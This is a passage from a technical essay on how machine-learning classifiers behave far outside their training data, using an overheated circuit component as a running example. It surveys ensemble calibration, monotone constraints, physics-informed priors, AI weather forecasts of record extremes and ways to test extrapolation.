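2. Find the members' average logit, then multiply each member's difference from it by c₂. A value above 1 increases the disagreement without moving the average, which mainly raises epistemic uncertainty.
3. Convert the new logits into probabilities and average them.

For two labels, the new logit of a member is

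(average logit + c₂ × (member's logit − average logit)) / c₁

JUCAL tries many pairs of constants on held-out examples and keeps the pair with the lowest negative log-likelihood. For each example, this penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the ensemble gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01.

For example, three members might have logits with slopes of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 in the direction of a trend. With c₂ = 1, all three become certain of the same label. With c₂ = 6, their differences from the average slope grow from −0.2, 0 and 0.2 to −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The slopes become −0.2, 1.0 and 2.2, so the member with the negative slope predicts the opposite label. The table shows the average probability with c₁ = 1.

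| Distance along the trend | c₂ = 1 | c₂ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 20 | more than 0.9999 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 1 | 2/3 |

In the limit, the ensemble has about 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty with c₂ = 6 and none with c₂ = 1. Changing c₁ can't have this effect, because dividing a slope by a positive number never changes its sign. Heiss and colleagues describe this difference in a remark on how various methods treat an input far along a trend. Temperature scaling can make the uncertainty disappear more slowly, but only changing c₂ can stop or reverse its disappearance.

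The limit changes abruptly, however. In this example, all the slopes are positive while c₂ is below 5, and the limit is 1. Just above 5, one member's slope becomes negative and the limit drops to 2/3. With five equally weighted members, the highest possible limit below 1 is 0.8, unless a slope is exactly zero. A small ensemble therefore can't represent a lasting 2% chance that a trend stops, though it can come close to a chosen level of confidence at a particular distance.

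Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with a full training set and one a tenth of the size. The ensembles combined language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. With 50 members, JUCAL gave a lower negative log-likelihood than the other corrections on all 12 datasets. Compared with the best existing methods across the experiments, it reduced negative log-likelihood by up to 15% and reduced by up to 20% the number of labels needed to include the correct one almost every time. Five members with JUCAL often did better than 50 with ordinary temperature scaling, and used about a tenth of the computation to make predictions.

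The estimated epistemic uncertainty of the 50-member ensembles also fell on all six tasks with the full training data, as it should. Estimated aleatoric uncertainty showed no such pattern.

These results are good, but they don't show how JUCAL performs far from its training data, because the test texts came from the same sources as the held-out texts it used to choose its constants. The evidence about distant inputs is a set of plots of artificial data, in which JUCAL widened the uncertain area away from the training examples.

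Ordinary held-out examples may also provide little information about c₂. At a distance of 1, the two settings in the table give 0.73 and 0.69, so it would take many examples to determine which is better. Yet the choice determines whether the ensemble ends up fully confident or only two-thirds confident at a distance where there are no examples.

### Why some deep networks drift towards a constant

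Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what seems to be the opposite of Hein's result. They tested image and text networks on eight datasets with several kinds of unfamiliar input, such as noisy photographs, sketches and new types of object. The networks' predictions came closer to a constant as the inputs became less familiar. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by how easily a simple model could learn to distinguish the new inputs from the training data.

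On unfamiliar inputs, the networks' outputs moved toward a constant that was roughly the best prediction one could make without looking at the input. For an ordinary classifier, that prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. Kang and colleagues examined the networks' layers to find out why. Training inputs produced strong signals that matched the directions each layer's weights responded to. Unfamiliar inputs matched less well, so their signals weakened from layer to layer. By the end, most of the output came from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds regardless of the input.

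Hein's proof and this experiment involve different ways of being far from the training data. Hein and colleagues make an input larger and larger, so, as they note, their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded. Kang and colleagues mostly use images whose pixel values stay within the usual limits but form unfamiliar patterns, and their theory covers only inputs of length 1 or less.

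Both effects can occur in the same network. The basic network in Kang's theoretical analysis has no added constants, so doubling the input doubles the logit. An unfamiliar pattern might match the weights so poorly that its logit is only 0.05. Multiplying all its values by 200 would raise the logit to 10, and the network would be almost certain. A camera can't produce an image with values that large, but a thermometer can easily give a reading far above any in the training data. Hein's result is therefore the relevant one for a network that receives a temperature reading, while Kang's is more relevant to one that receives a photograph of a burning circuit board.

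Drifting towards a constant can be worse than returning to 0.5. Suppose 18% of the boards in the training photographs had failed. A network that drifted all the way to the constant would give the burning board an 18% chance of failure, so it would predict survival with 0.82 confidence. Kang and colleagues call the constant a "maximally cautious prediction", but it is cautious only if the labels are fairly balanced.

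Kang and colleagues propose using the drift by training networks to predict rewards of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so the network drifts towards declining. For the circuit boards, always answering "survives" earns 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 4, or 0.10, which is slightly better than declining, so the designers would need a larger penalty for missed failures. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions to the drift, such as images altered to fool a network, and admit that they can't fully predict when the drift will happen.

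### A test in which the true probabilities are known

With real data, we rarely know which probability would have been correct far from the training examples, so Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, generated artificial data from known formulas. Each input was a point on a plane, and the probability of its label depended only on its distance from the centre. They compared four kinds of neural network with a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates how densely the examples of each label cover the plane.

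Most of the training points lay within a radius of 20 or 30, while the test points lay at radii of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000. For these test points, most of the neural networks gave one label a probability of about 1, with practically no uncertainty. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5, with high uncertainty.

The formulas that generate the two main datasets make one label almost certain far from the training data. At a radius of 80, the other label has a chance of less than 2 in 100 million. The networks' confident answers were therefore right, just as network A is right about the overheated component, and the Gaussian process was much too cautious. Grefsrud and colleagues count the networks' behaviour as a failure because they wanted high uncertainty far from the data. But they also found that the networks matched the true probabilities almost perfectly in the outer part of one dataset.

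Another of their experiments shows that this success means little. They gave both labels identical distributions, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the training data, the predictions of three of the four types of network still varied greatly with the training settings and even with the direction from the centre. The data had no trend to continue, but the networks extended whatever slopes training had left them with.

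The fourth type, an evidential network, did give 0.5 with some settings. Such a network predicts a distribution over the label probabilities, which is supposed to be wide when there is little evidence for any label. Here its uncertainty stayed near zero, as if there were strong evidence that both labels were equally likely. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the basic design has no mechanism for recognising inputs far from the training data. Some later versions train on examples of unfamiliar data, and others add a model of how common the network's internal features are.

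Grefsrud and colleagues also tried many network sizes and training settings on the main datasets. ReLU networks that avoided extreme probabilities far from the training data had generally learned the ordinary data poorly. Replacing ReLU with tanh, which levels off, sometimes raised the uncertainty without harming accuracy. The study covers only a few simple datasets, and the researchers warn against generalizing from it.

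### Models that have already learned from other tables

TabPFN, a recent type of classifier, trains on millions of artificial tables before it sees the user's data. The user then gives it a table of labelled examples and the new cases, and it predicts labels for the new cases without further training. Its assumptions about how trends continue therefore come from the artificial tables. *TabPFN* (2025), a study of the model's statistical uses, warns that the model may do systematically worse on problems that those tables represent poorly.

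McCarter (2025), in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?*, gave the original TabPFN two training examples, one from each class, at −1 and +1. TabPFN became less confident far beyond these points, more like an RBF network, whereas logistic regression would become steadily more confident. The curves of version 2 were "bumpy". Two examples are too few to establish a trend, so caution was reasonable, and we can't infer from this experiment what TabPFN would do after dozens of hot components had failed.

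Studies of numerical predictions have had mixed results. *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports that version 2 has trouble continuing a trend beyond the values it has seen. It attributes this to the artificial tables used in training, where examples and test cases came from the same distribution, so the correct answers seldom lay outside the observed range. But *TabularMath* found that version 2.5 followed answers beyond the training range, with a median R² of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Only 7.8% of its answers there were exactly right. The two studies tested different versions on different tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the model improved or the problems suited it better.

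*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compares nine tabular foundation models, including four versions of TabPFN. In one task, the models learned to predict voter turnout from data on other parts of the United States and were then tested on the South. The other tasks involved loan repayment and lead in children's blood. Performance fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

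These drops are small, but voters in the South differ far less from the training data than the overheated component, which is 380 degrees outside the training range. The scale also measures only whether a model ranks likely cases above unlikely ones, so a very overconfident model could still score well. None of these studies establishes how confident these models would be about the component.

### The answers side by side

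The table assumes that failures became more common with heat in the training data and that no training component had salt on it.

| Classifier | Probability of failure at 500 °C | Why | With a very large amount of salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Practically 1 | The logit continues in a straight line | Certain of one label, unless the salt weight is zero |
| ReLU network | Practically 1, or practically 0 if the last slope points down | The logit is a straight line after the last bend | Certain of one label, unless salt has no effect on the logits |
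| Either of these after temperature scaling | The same, but reached further out | Division doesn't change the sign of a slope | The same, but reached further out |
| RBF network, or Gaussian process with a similar bump | About 0.5 | The influence of the examples fades with distance | About 0.5 |
| Decision tree or random forest | The same as for the hottest training components | No threshold lies beyond the data | No change, because the tree ignores salt |
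| Network with a Gaussian distribution over its weights | A constant below 1 | The average logit and its spread grow equally fast | Near 0.5 if the sign of the salt slope is unknown |
| The same network with infinitely many possible bends | Lower, and eventually 0.5 | The spread grows faster than the average logit | Eventually 0.5 |
| Ensemble of ReLU networks | Practically 1 if all the slopes point up | Each member continues its own line | Members split if their salt slopes have different signs |
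| The same ensemble after JUCAL | Practically 1, or a mixture if c₂ reverses a slope | c₂ multiplies the differences between slopes | Members split more easily if c₂ is above 1 |
| Deep network that sees a photograph | May drift towards the share of failures in the training data | Weak signals leave mostly the added constants | May drift the same way if the salt looks unfamiliar |
| TabPFN | Unknown | Its assumptions come from artificial tables | Unknown |

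## Building prior knowledge into a classifier and testing it

None of these classifiers contains any information about solder. At 500 °C, each gives whatever answer its formula produces, so engineers with knowledge beyond the training data have to build it in. They can restrict which curves a classifier learns, specify its predictions outside the training range, or combine it with a physical model.

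### Requiring that heat never helps

A monotone constraint stops a classifier from learning that more heat makes failure less likely. Boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, can enforce this constraint during training. When a tree splits the examples by temperature, the algorithm rejects the split if the hotter side would get a lower score for failure. It also prevents later splits from reversing this order.

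Suppose the 59 hottest components below 119 °C all failed, but one at 120 °C survived. An unconstrained tree might create a leaf for the survivor and predict survival at every higher temperature. A monotone model has to group the survivor with the other hot components, which gives a failure probability of about 59/60, or 0.98. The prediction is the same at 500 °C, because the constraint prevents a reversal but adds no information about melting solder. A similar constraint on salt would have no effect, because trees never split on an input that didn't vary in the training data.

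A lattice is a table of values at chosen grid points, with interpolation between them. It is monotone if no value is lower than its neighbour on the colder side. Inputs beyond the last grid point usually get that point's value, so a grid that ends at 120 °C behaves like the trees. An engineer can add a grid point at 600 °C, but the data and the constraint require only that its value be no lower than the one at 120 °C, so the engineer still has to choose the value.

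A neural network is monotone if all its weights are zero or positive and no unit's output falls when its input rises. Requiring this rules out network B from the earlier example, whose extra bend turned near-certain failure into near-certain survival, but it allows network A, which put the chance of survival below 1 in 10^52. The output of a ReLU network with no negative weights can't become less steep as temperature rises, so it can't level off at a more sensible probability. Units that saturate, such as tanh, avoid this problem.

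All these models can also satisfy the constraint by ignoring temperature, since a prediction that stays constant as temperature rises never falls. If hot components in the training data nearly always carry a large current, a classifier might rely on current alone. It would then predict that a component heated to 500 °C by a fire will survive if it carries an ordinary current. Engineers therefore need to check that a monotone classifier responds to temperature.

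### When someone is trying to fool the classifier

Monotone constraints also help against deliberate manipulation. Suppose a malware detector starts with a logit of −1, adds 3 for a suspicious instruction and subtracts 0.1 for each harmless piece of text. A malicious file with that instruction has a logit of 2, or a 0.88 probability of being malware. If its author adds 100 harmless pieces of text, the logit drops to −8 and the probability to 0.0003, although the file does the same damage.

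Adding content to a file can never raise its chance of escaping a monotone detector, because added content can't lower the score. An attacker can add far more harmless text than any training file contained, and a detected file will still be detected. The guarantee holds that far from the training data because the model is built to be monotone for every input.

But it covers only additions, so a malware author can still remove, rewrite or encrypt the suspicious instruction. Malware that the detector already missed also remains undetected. The detector can't use evidence that a file is harmless, which may cause more false alarms. Designers can make exceptions for evidence that an attacker can't easily forge, such as a trusted publisher's digital signature.

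### What constraints cost in accuracy

In a study of prostate cancer, constraints had almost no effect on accuracy. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 treated patients to predict who would be alive ten years later. They asked five clinicians which measurements should always raise or lower the chance of survival. After discussing the answers with a clinical colleague, they constrained nine of the 23 inputs, including age and cancer stage.

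Boosted trees trained on 68,345 patients sometimes learned the opposite of what the clinicians expected, even in ranges with plenty of data. The constraints removed these reversals. The trees scored 0.77 at ranking survivors above non-survivors with or without the constraints, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, 300 times for each size, the constraints improved performance only in sets of 100 or 200 patients.

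These results are reassuring about ordinary patients. But the test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so equal scores don't show that the two models would agree about a patient with far more extreme measurements.

A small loss in performance doesn't show that the constraints are correct, either. Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, proves that the best constrained model can't be worse than the best model that leaves out the constrained inputs. If a model ignores an input, its output stays flat as that input changes, which satisfies any monotone constraint on the input, even an incorrect one. Adding the constraint therefore reduces performance by at most as much as removing the input would, which is almost nothing if other inputs contain the same information.

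Kriuk tested this by using boosted trees to classify 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia as controlled burns, uncontrolled burns or wildfires. The constraints applied to temperature, humidity, wind and rain, with directions estimated from the training data. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts all three labels equally.

| Inputs | Without constraints | With constraints | Cost |
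|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and map coordinates | 0.832 | 0.784 | 0.047 |
| Weather only | 0.736 | 0.389 | 0.347 |

The same kind of constraint lowered the score seven times as much when the trees couldn't use the coordinates. Trees given only the coordinates scored 0.703, so they could do fairly well without the weather, and the smaller loss in the first row is weak evidence that the assumed directions were nearly right. The second row suggests that those directions fit these records badly, since always predicting the most common label scores 0.313.

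One possible explanation is that people schedule controlled burns for certain weather. The labels would then partly reflect human decisions, just as the recorded deaths of pneumonia patients with asthma reflected the intensive care they received. The directions could be right for how fiercely a fire burns but wrong for these labels.

Kriuk also tested the models on areas of the map that were missing from the training data, which is closer to extrapolation. With coordinates included, the measured drop in performance shrank to 0.018. But inconsistencies between models elsewhere in the study were as large as 0.022, so this drop is too small to interpret. He warns that a constraint in the wrong direction can do great harm on unfamiliar inputs without affecting ordinary test scores.

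### Where the directions come from

Surveying five clinicians is manageable for 23 inputs, but not for thousands. A language model could suggest directions for all of them in minutes, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of suggestions. If each suggestion had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only a 63% chance that nine were all right.

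The question also has to match the data. A language model would probably answer that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. This is true of untreated patients, but the hospital records described earlier showed the opposite. A constraint based on that answer would be wrong for a model that predicts recorded deaths, though it would suit one that predicts what happens without treatment.

Developers can measure a language model's reliability by asking it about inputs whose effects experiments have already established. These should include obscure inputs, since the effects of well-known ones appear in many texts. Agreement between several language models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they learned from much of the same text.

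### Priors on slopes

In a Bayesian model, an engineer can put the direction into the prior by giving zero probability to slopes with the wrong sign. In the earlier example, the humidity slope had a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 4, and the probability of failure never rose above 0.54, however humid the component was. Removing the negative slopes raises that probability to 0.97 at ten units of humidity. At higher humidity it approaches 1, because any positive slope, however small, eventually produces a large logit.

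Knowing that humidity never helps doesn't justify that much certainty, since humidity might have no effect at all. A prior can include this possibility. If it gives a 30% chance that the slope is exactly zero, and the chance of failure in that case is 50%, the probability of failure approaches 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 as humidity rises.

A prior can also limit the size of a slope. Engelke and colleagues describe a regression method that assumes a curve changes no faster outside the training range than inside it. We can apply the same idea to a logit. The earlier logistic model has a logit of 4 at 120 °C and a slope of 0.2 per degree. If the slope can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2 above 120 °C, the logit at 500 °C lies between −72 and 80. That range includes near-certain survival and near-certain failure, so we can't predict either one from the size limit alone. If we also know that the slope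 is never negative, the logit lies between 4 and 80, and the probability of failure is at least 0.98.

A Gaussian process can also include knowledge of whether the curve should rise or fall. The slope of its random curve is itself a Gaussian process, so an engineer can add artificial observations that the slope is positive at chosen temperatures. These have to continue to 500 °C, because if they stop at 120 °C, the curve soon returns to even odds. They also have to be close enough together to stop the curve from dipping between them.

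However, slopes that can't be negative have a positive average. Suppose the prior for the slope at each temperature has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 logits per degree. The positive values average about 0.04. If we treat each temperature separately, the logit rises by about 15 between 120 °C and 500 °C. The engineer specified only a direction, but the model now puts the chance of survival below one in a million. Doubling the standard deviation would double the rise, even though the engineer has learned nothing more about heat.

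### Telling the model what happens outside the range

An engineer can also add made-up training examples, such as components at 500 °C labelled as failures. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give every class equal probability on images of noise, and the same technique works with any other target, such as a 0.999 probability of failure.

The examples have to cover the whole region of interest. In the RBF network described earlier, the influence of an example disappears within about 35 °C, so examples at 500 °C would not change the prediction at 300 °C. The examples also need values for every other input, because the classifier learns nothing about salt if none of the made-up components has salt on it. With five inputs and 20 values of each, there are 3.2 million combinations.

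Specifying a whole curve is often easier. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, train a network to predict a number while keeping its average response to one input close to a curve with a known shape. The network minimizes

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × mismatch with the curve

where λ sets how much the curve counts. To find the average response at a given age, for example, the method sets every training example to that age and averages the predictions. It needs no measured outcomes for this step, so it can also compare the network with the curve at ages missing from the training data.

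In one experiment, Claes and colleagues predicted the strength of concrete, which they assumed to rise with the logarithm of its age. They trained on 25 to 100 samples no more than 15 days old and tested on 706 older ones. Enforcing this relationship only at the training ages helped a little with 100 samples and not at all with fewer. Enforcing it at evenly spaced ages across the whole range brought the error close to that of networks trained on samples of all ages. The results were similar when they predicted the pH of lakes and rivers from alkalinity and other data, training on alkalinity values below 250 and testing on higher ones.

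They then replaced the logarithm with a square root, which keeps rising much faster. When the training data covered all ages, this wrong curve was no better than having no curve. Outside the training range, though, even this rough approximation did nearly as well as the logarithm and better than the network's own extrapolation.

How well the wrong curve works probably depends on how far out the test samples were. If both curves match at 1 and 15 days, the square root predicts about 1.2 times the logarithm's total gain by 28 days, a standard age for testing concrete, but almost three times by 365 days.

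For the component, an engineer could specify an average logit that rises to 6.9 (a probability of 0.999) and then levels off. This would correct both the logistic model's excessive certainty and the RBF network's 50% prediction. But because the method controls only the average, the classifier could still match the curve while predicting that heat makes half the components fail and protects the other half. Claes and colleagues suggest also constraining the response of individual examples.

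### Limits instead of exact values

Engineers often know a range of plausible answers but not the exact curve. In *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, Hay and Sharon (2026) start from a rough guess at the unknown function, called an "anchor", and a limit on how wrong that guess can be. If a model's extrapolation is further from the anchor than this limit, they move it to the nearest function within the limit. They prove that this never increases the error outside the training range, provided the limit is correct.

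One test fitted a polynomial to noisy measurements of a fading oscillation and used it to predict what came next. The anchor was zero, with a limit of 1.2. The correction reduced the error by 0.58, from 1.74 to 1.15, which is within the theory's guaranteed range of 0.35 to 0.61.

The same idea works for the logit of a single component. Suppose an engineer is sure that the chance of survival at 500 °C lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, so the logit for failure lies between 4.6 and 9.2. Restricting the logit to this range lowers the logistic model's value from 80 to 9.2 and raises the RBF network's from about 0 to 4.6. Both changes move the logit closer to the true value if the engineer is right. But if the component is made of silicon carbide, the true logit lies outside this range, and the correction can make a good prediction worse.

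Hay and Sharon also use the error inside the training range to calculate limits on the error outside it, but these limits can be very wide. With 20 polynomial terms and training data covering 95% of an interval, the error in the last 5% could be about 610 times the error in the rest. Even this limit holds only if the true function is a combination of those 20 terms. A good fit inside the training range is therefore weak evidence of a good fit just outside it, unless we already know what kind of function we are fitting.

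### Adding a learned correction to a physical model

Another approach is to start with a physical model and train a network to correct it:

prediction = physical model + learned correction

This lets the physics determine the broad behaviour and the data adjust the details, but the formula does not limit the correction where there are no data.

Claes and colleagues tested one such method, APHYNITY, which trains the physical part and the network together and keeps the network's correction as small as it can. On concrete older than the training samples, APHYNITY did about as badly as a network with no knowledge of the curve, even though it had the logarithm built in. A method that first fits the physical part and then trains the network on the remaining errors did much better. Both methods generally extrapolated well on an artificial problem where the effects really were additive.

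A simple safeguard is to cap the network's correction to the physical model. If the physical model gives the component a logit of 6.9 and the network can change it by at most 2, the failure probability stays between 0.993 and 0.9999. The cap should be looser inside the training range, where the data can show that the physical model is wrong.

### Physical and AI models on record-breaking weather

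Weather forecasting offers a large-scale comparison of physical models with models that learn from data. These models predict numbers, such as the temperature in three days, so the results don't apply directly to classifiers.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) tested AI models trained on weather from 1979 to 2017. A record was any value more extreme than all those in that period for the same place and calendar month. The test data for 2020 contained 162,751 heat records and many cold and wind records. Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES, the leading physical model, on temperatures overall, but HRES was better on records at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated heat records, and the error was larger when the previous record was broken by a wider margin.

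In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair. The AI models were trained to minimize squared error, so they predicted the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates a single outcome. Suppose the record is 39 °C, and there is a 30% chance of 41 °C and a 70% chance of 36 °C. A model that predicts the average will forecast 37.5 °C, which is below the record despite the 30% chance of breaking it.

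They instead compared models that give probabilities on heat in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, two AI models had Brier scores for record heat 24% and 21% lower (better) than the European physical ensemble's. Depending on the forecast length, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% and 11–21% for the AI models. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI models still had better Brier scores.

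The study covers only one year and one variable, and the ranking depended partly on which dataset was used as the truth. The AI models still won when measurements from 5,778 weather stations were the standard, but by smaller margins. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation.

I find their criticism convincing about probabilities. Their Brier scores are the part of this debate most relevant to classifiers, because whether a record will occur is a yes-or-no question. The scores show that physical equations don't guarantee well-judged confidence and that learned models can do well slightly beyond their data. But a record in London may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid, which the model has seen many times, and most records are broken by a few degrees at most. The component at 500 °C is much further outside the classifier's training data.

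### Keeping some doubt

However an engineer encodes the knowledge, one of the premises behind it may be false. A simple way to include this risk is to mix the knowledge-based probability with a fallback:

p = (1 − r) × p_k + r × p_0

Here p_k is the probability of failure if the premises hold, r is the chance that at least one of them is false, and p_0 is the probability of failure in that case. With p_k = 0.999, r = 0.02 and p_0 = 0.5, the result is 0.989. Even if p_k were 1, the result would be only 0.99, so further evidence about solder can't raise it above that.

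Meinke and Hein's formula has the same form, but its r is the chance that the input is unfamiliar. A component at 500 °C is certainly unfamiliar, so the formula would give a confidence of 0.5. Here we need the chance that our knowledge doesn't apply to the component.

The fallback, p_0, should reflect what would probably be true if a premise failed. If the most likely problem is a broken thermometer, the component is probably at an ordinary temperature, and p_0 is nearer 0.02 than 0.5. The value of r also has to account for the reading. In the earlier example, 100 of every 110 readings of 500 °C came from faulty sensors, so r was 0.91 and the formula gives 11%, as before. An engineer who instead set r to the overall fault rate of 1 in 10,000 would be far too confident.

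Novelty scores can help to set r, which can be close to zero inside the training range and small for an input that only continues the trend. For a component that also has salt on it, an engineer might choose 0.5, which lowers the probability of failure to 0.75 if the fallback gives both outcomes equal probability.

### What overconfidence costs

A little doubt is useful under log loss, the −ln p penalty that JUCAL also uses, because it reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction. That penalty is 9.2 at 0.9999 confidence but only 3.0 at 0.95. The last two columns of the table give the average penalty for two possible survival rates.

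| Predicted probability of failure | Penalty if it fails | Penalty if it survives | Average if 1 in 100 survive | Average if 1 in 1,000 survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 3.0 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| 0.989 | 0.011 | 4.5 | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.092 | 0.009 |
| Logit of 80 | Almost 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

A forecast of 0.9999 beats 0.95 only if fewer than about 1 in 120 components survive. The logistic model's forecast, a logit of 80, does worse than 0.95 even if only 1 in 1,000 survive. The mixed forecast of 0.989 is never far from the best in the table, so it is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know the survival rate.

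### Holding out the most extreme examples

Ordinary tests set aside random examples, so they mostly measure performance inside the training range. A better test of extrapolation is to set a cut-off, for example training on components up to 105 °C and testing on those between 105 °C and 120 °C. Repeating this with several cut-offs shows whether errors grow with distance from the training range. Wessel and colleagues similarly recommend retraining weather models with extreme events removed from the training data.

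Engineers should choose held-out examples for their extreme inputs, not their outcomes. If they tested a classifier only on components that had failed, one that always predicted failure would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem because they selected record-breaking weather, which can favour a model that forecasts too many extremes. They therefore ran a second test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

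There are usually too few held-out extremes to test very high confidence. Suppose the classifier predicts failure for 59 held-out components and all 59 fail. The chance of this result is 99% if the true failure rate is 0.9999 and 55% if it is 0.99, so the result barely favours the higher rate.

Data on many similar products can help estimate how often trends fail. If engineers repeated the test for 200 types of component and the trend reversed in four, 2% would be a reasonable starting point for the chance that a trend fails. With only four reversals, the true rate could easily be twice as high.

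But all these tests cover short steps. Going from 105 °C to 120 °C is only 15 degrees, whereas the component at 500 °C is 380 degrees beyond the data. Networks A and B would do equally well on almost any of these tests, and no test below 120 °C can show what happens when solder melts. Engelke and colleagues point out that any statistical guarantee in a region without data needs additional assumptions.

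Engineers can check whether a classifier's predictions match their beliefs without collecting new labels. For each component in the test set, they can raise the input temperature in steps to 500 °C and look for any drop in the predicted probability of failure. Network B would fail this check. Engineers can also add salt to the inputs and check that the classifier's confidence falls. To find out whether their beliefs about heat are correct, they would have to heat some real components and see which ones fail.
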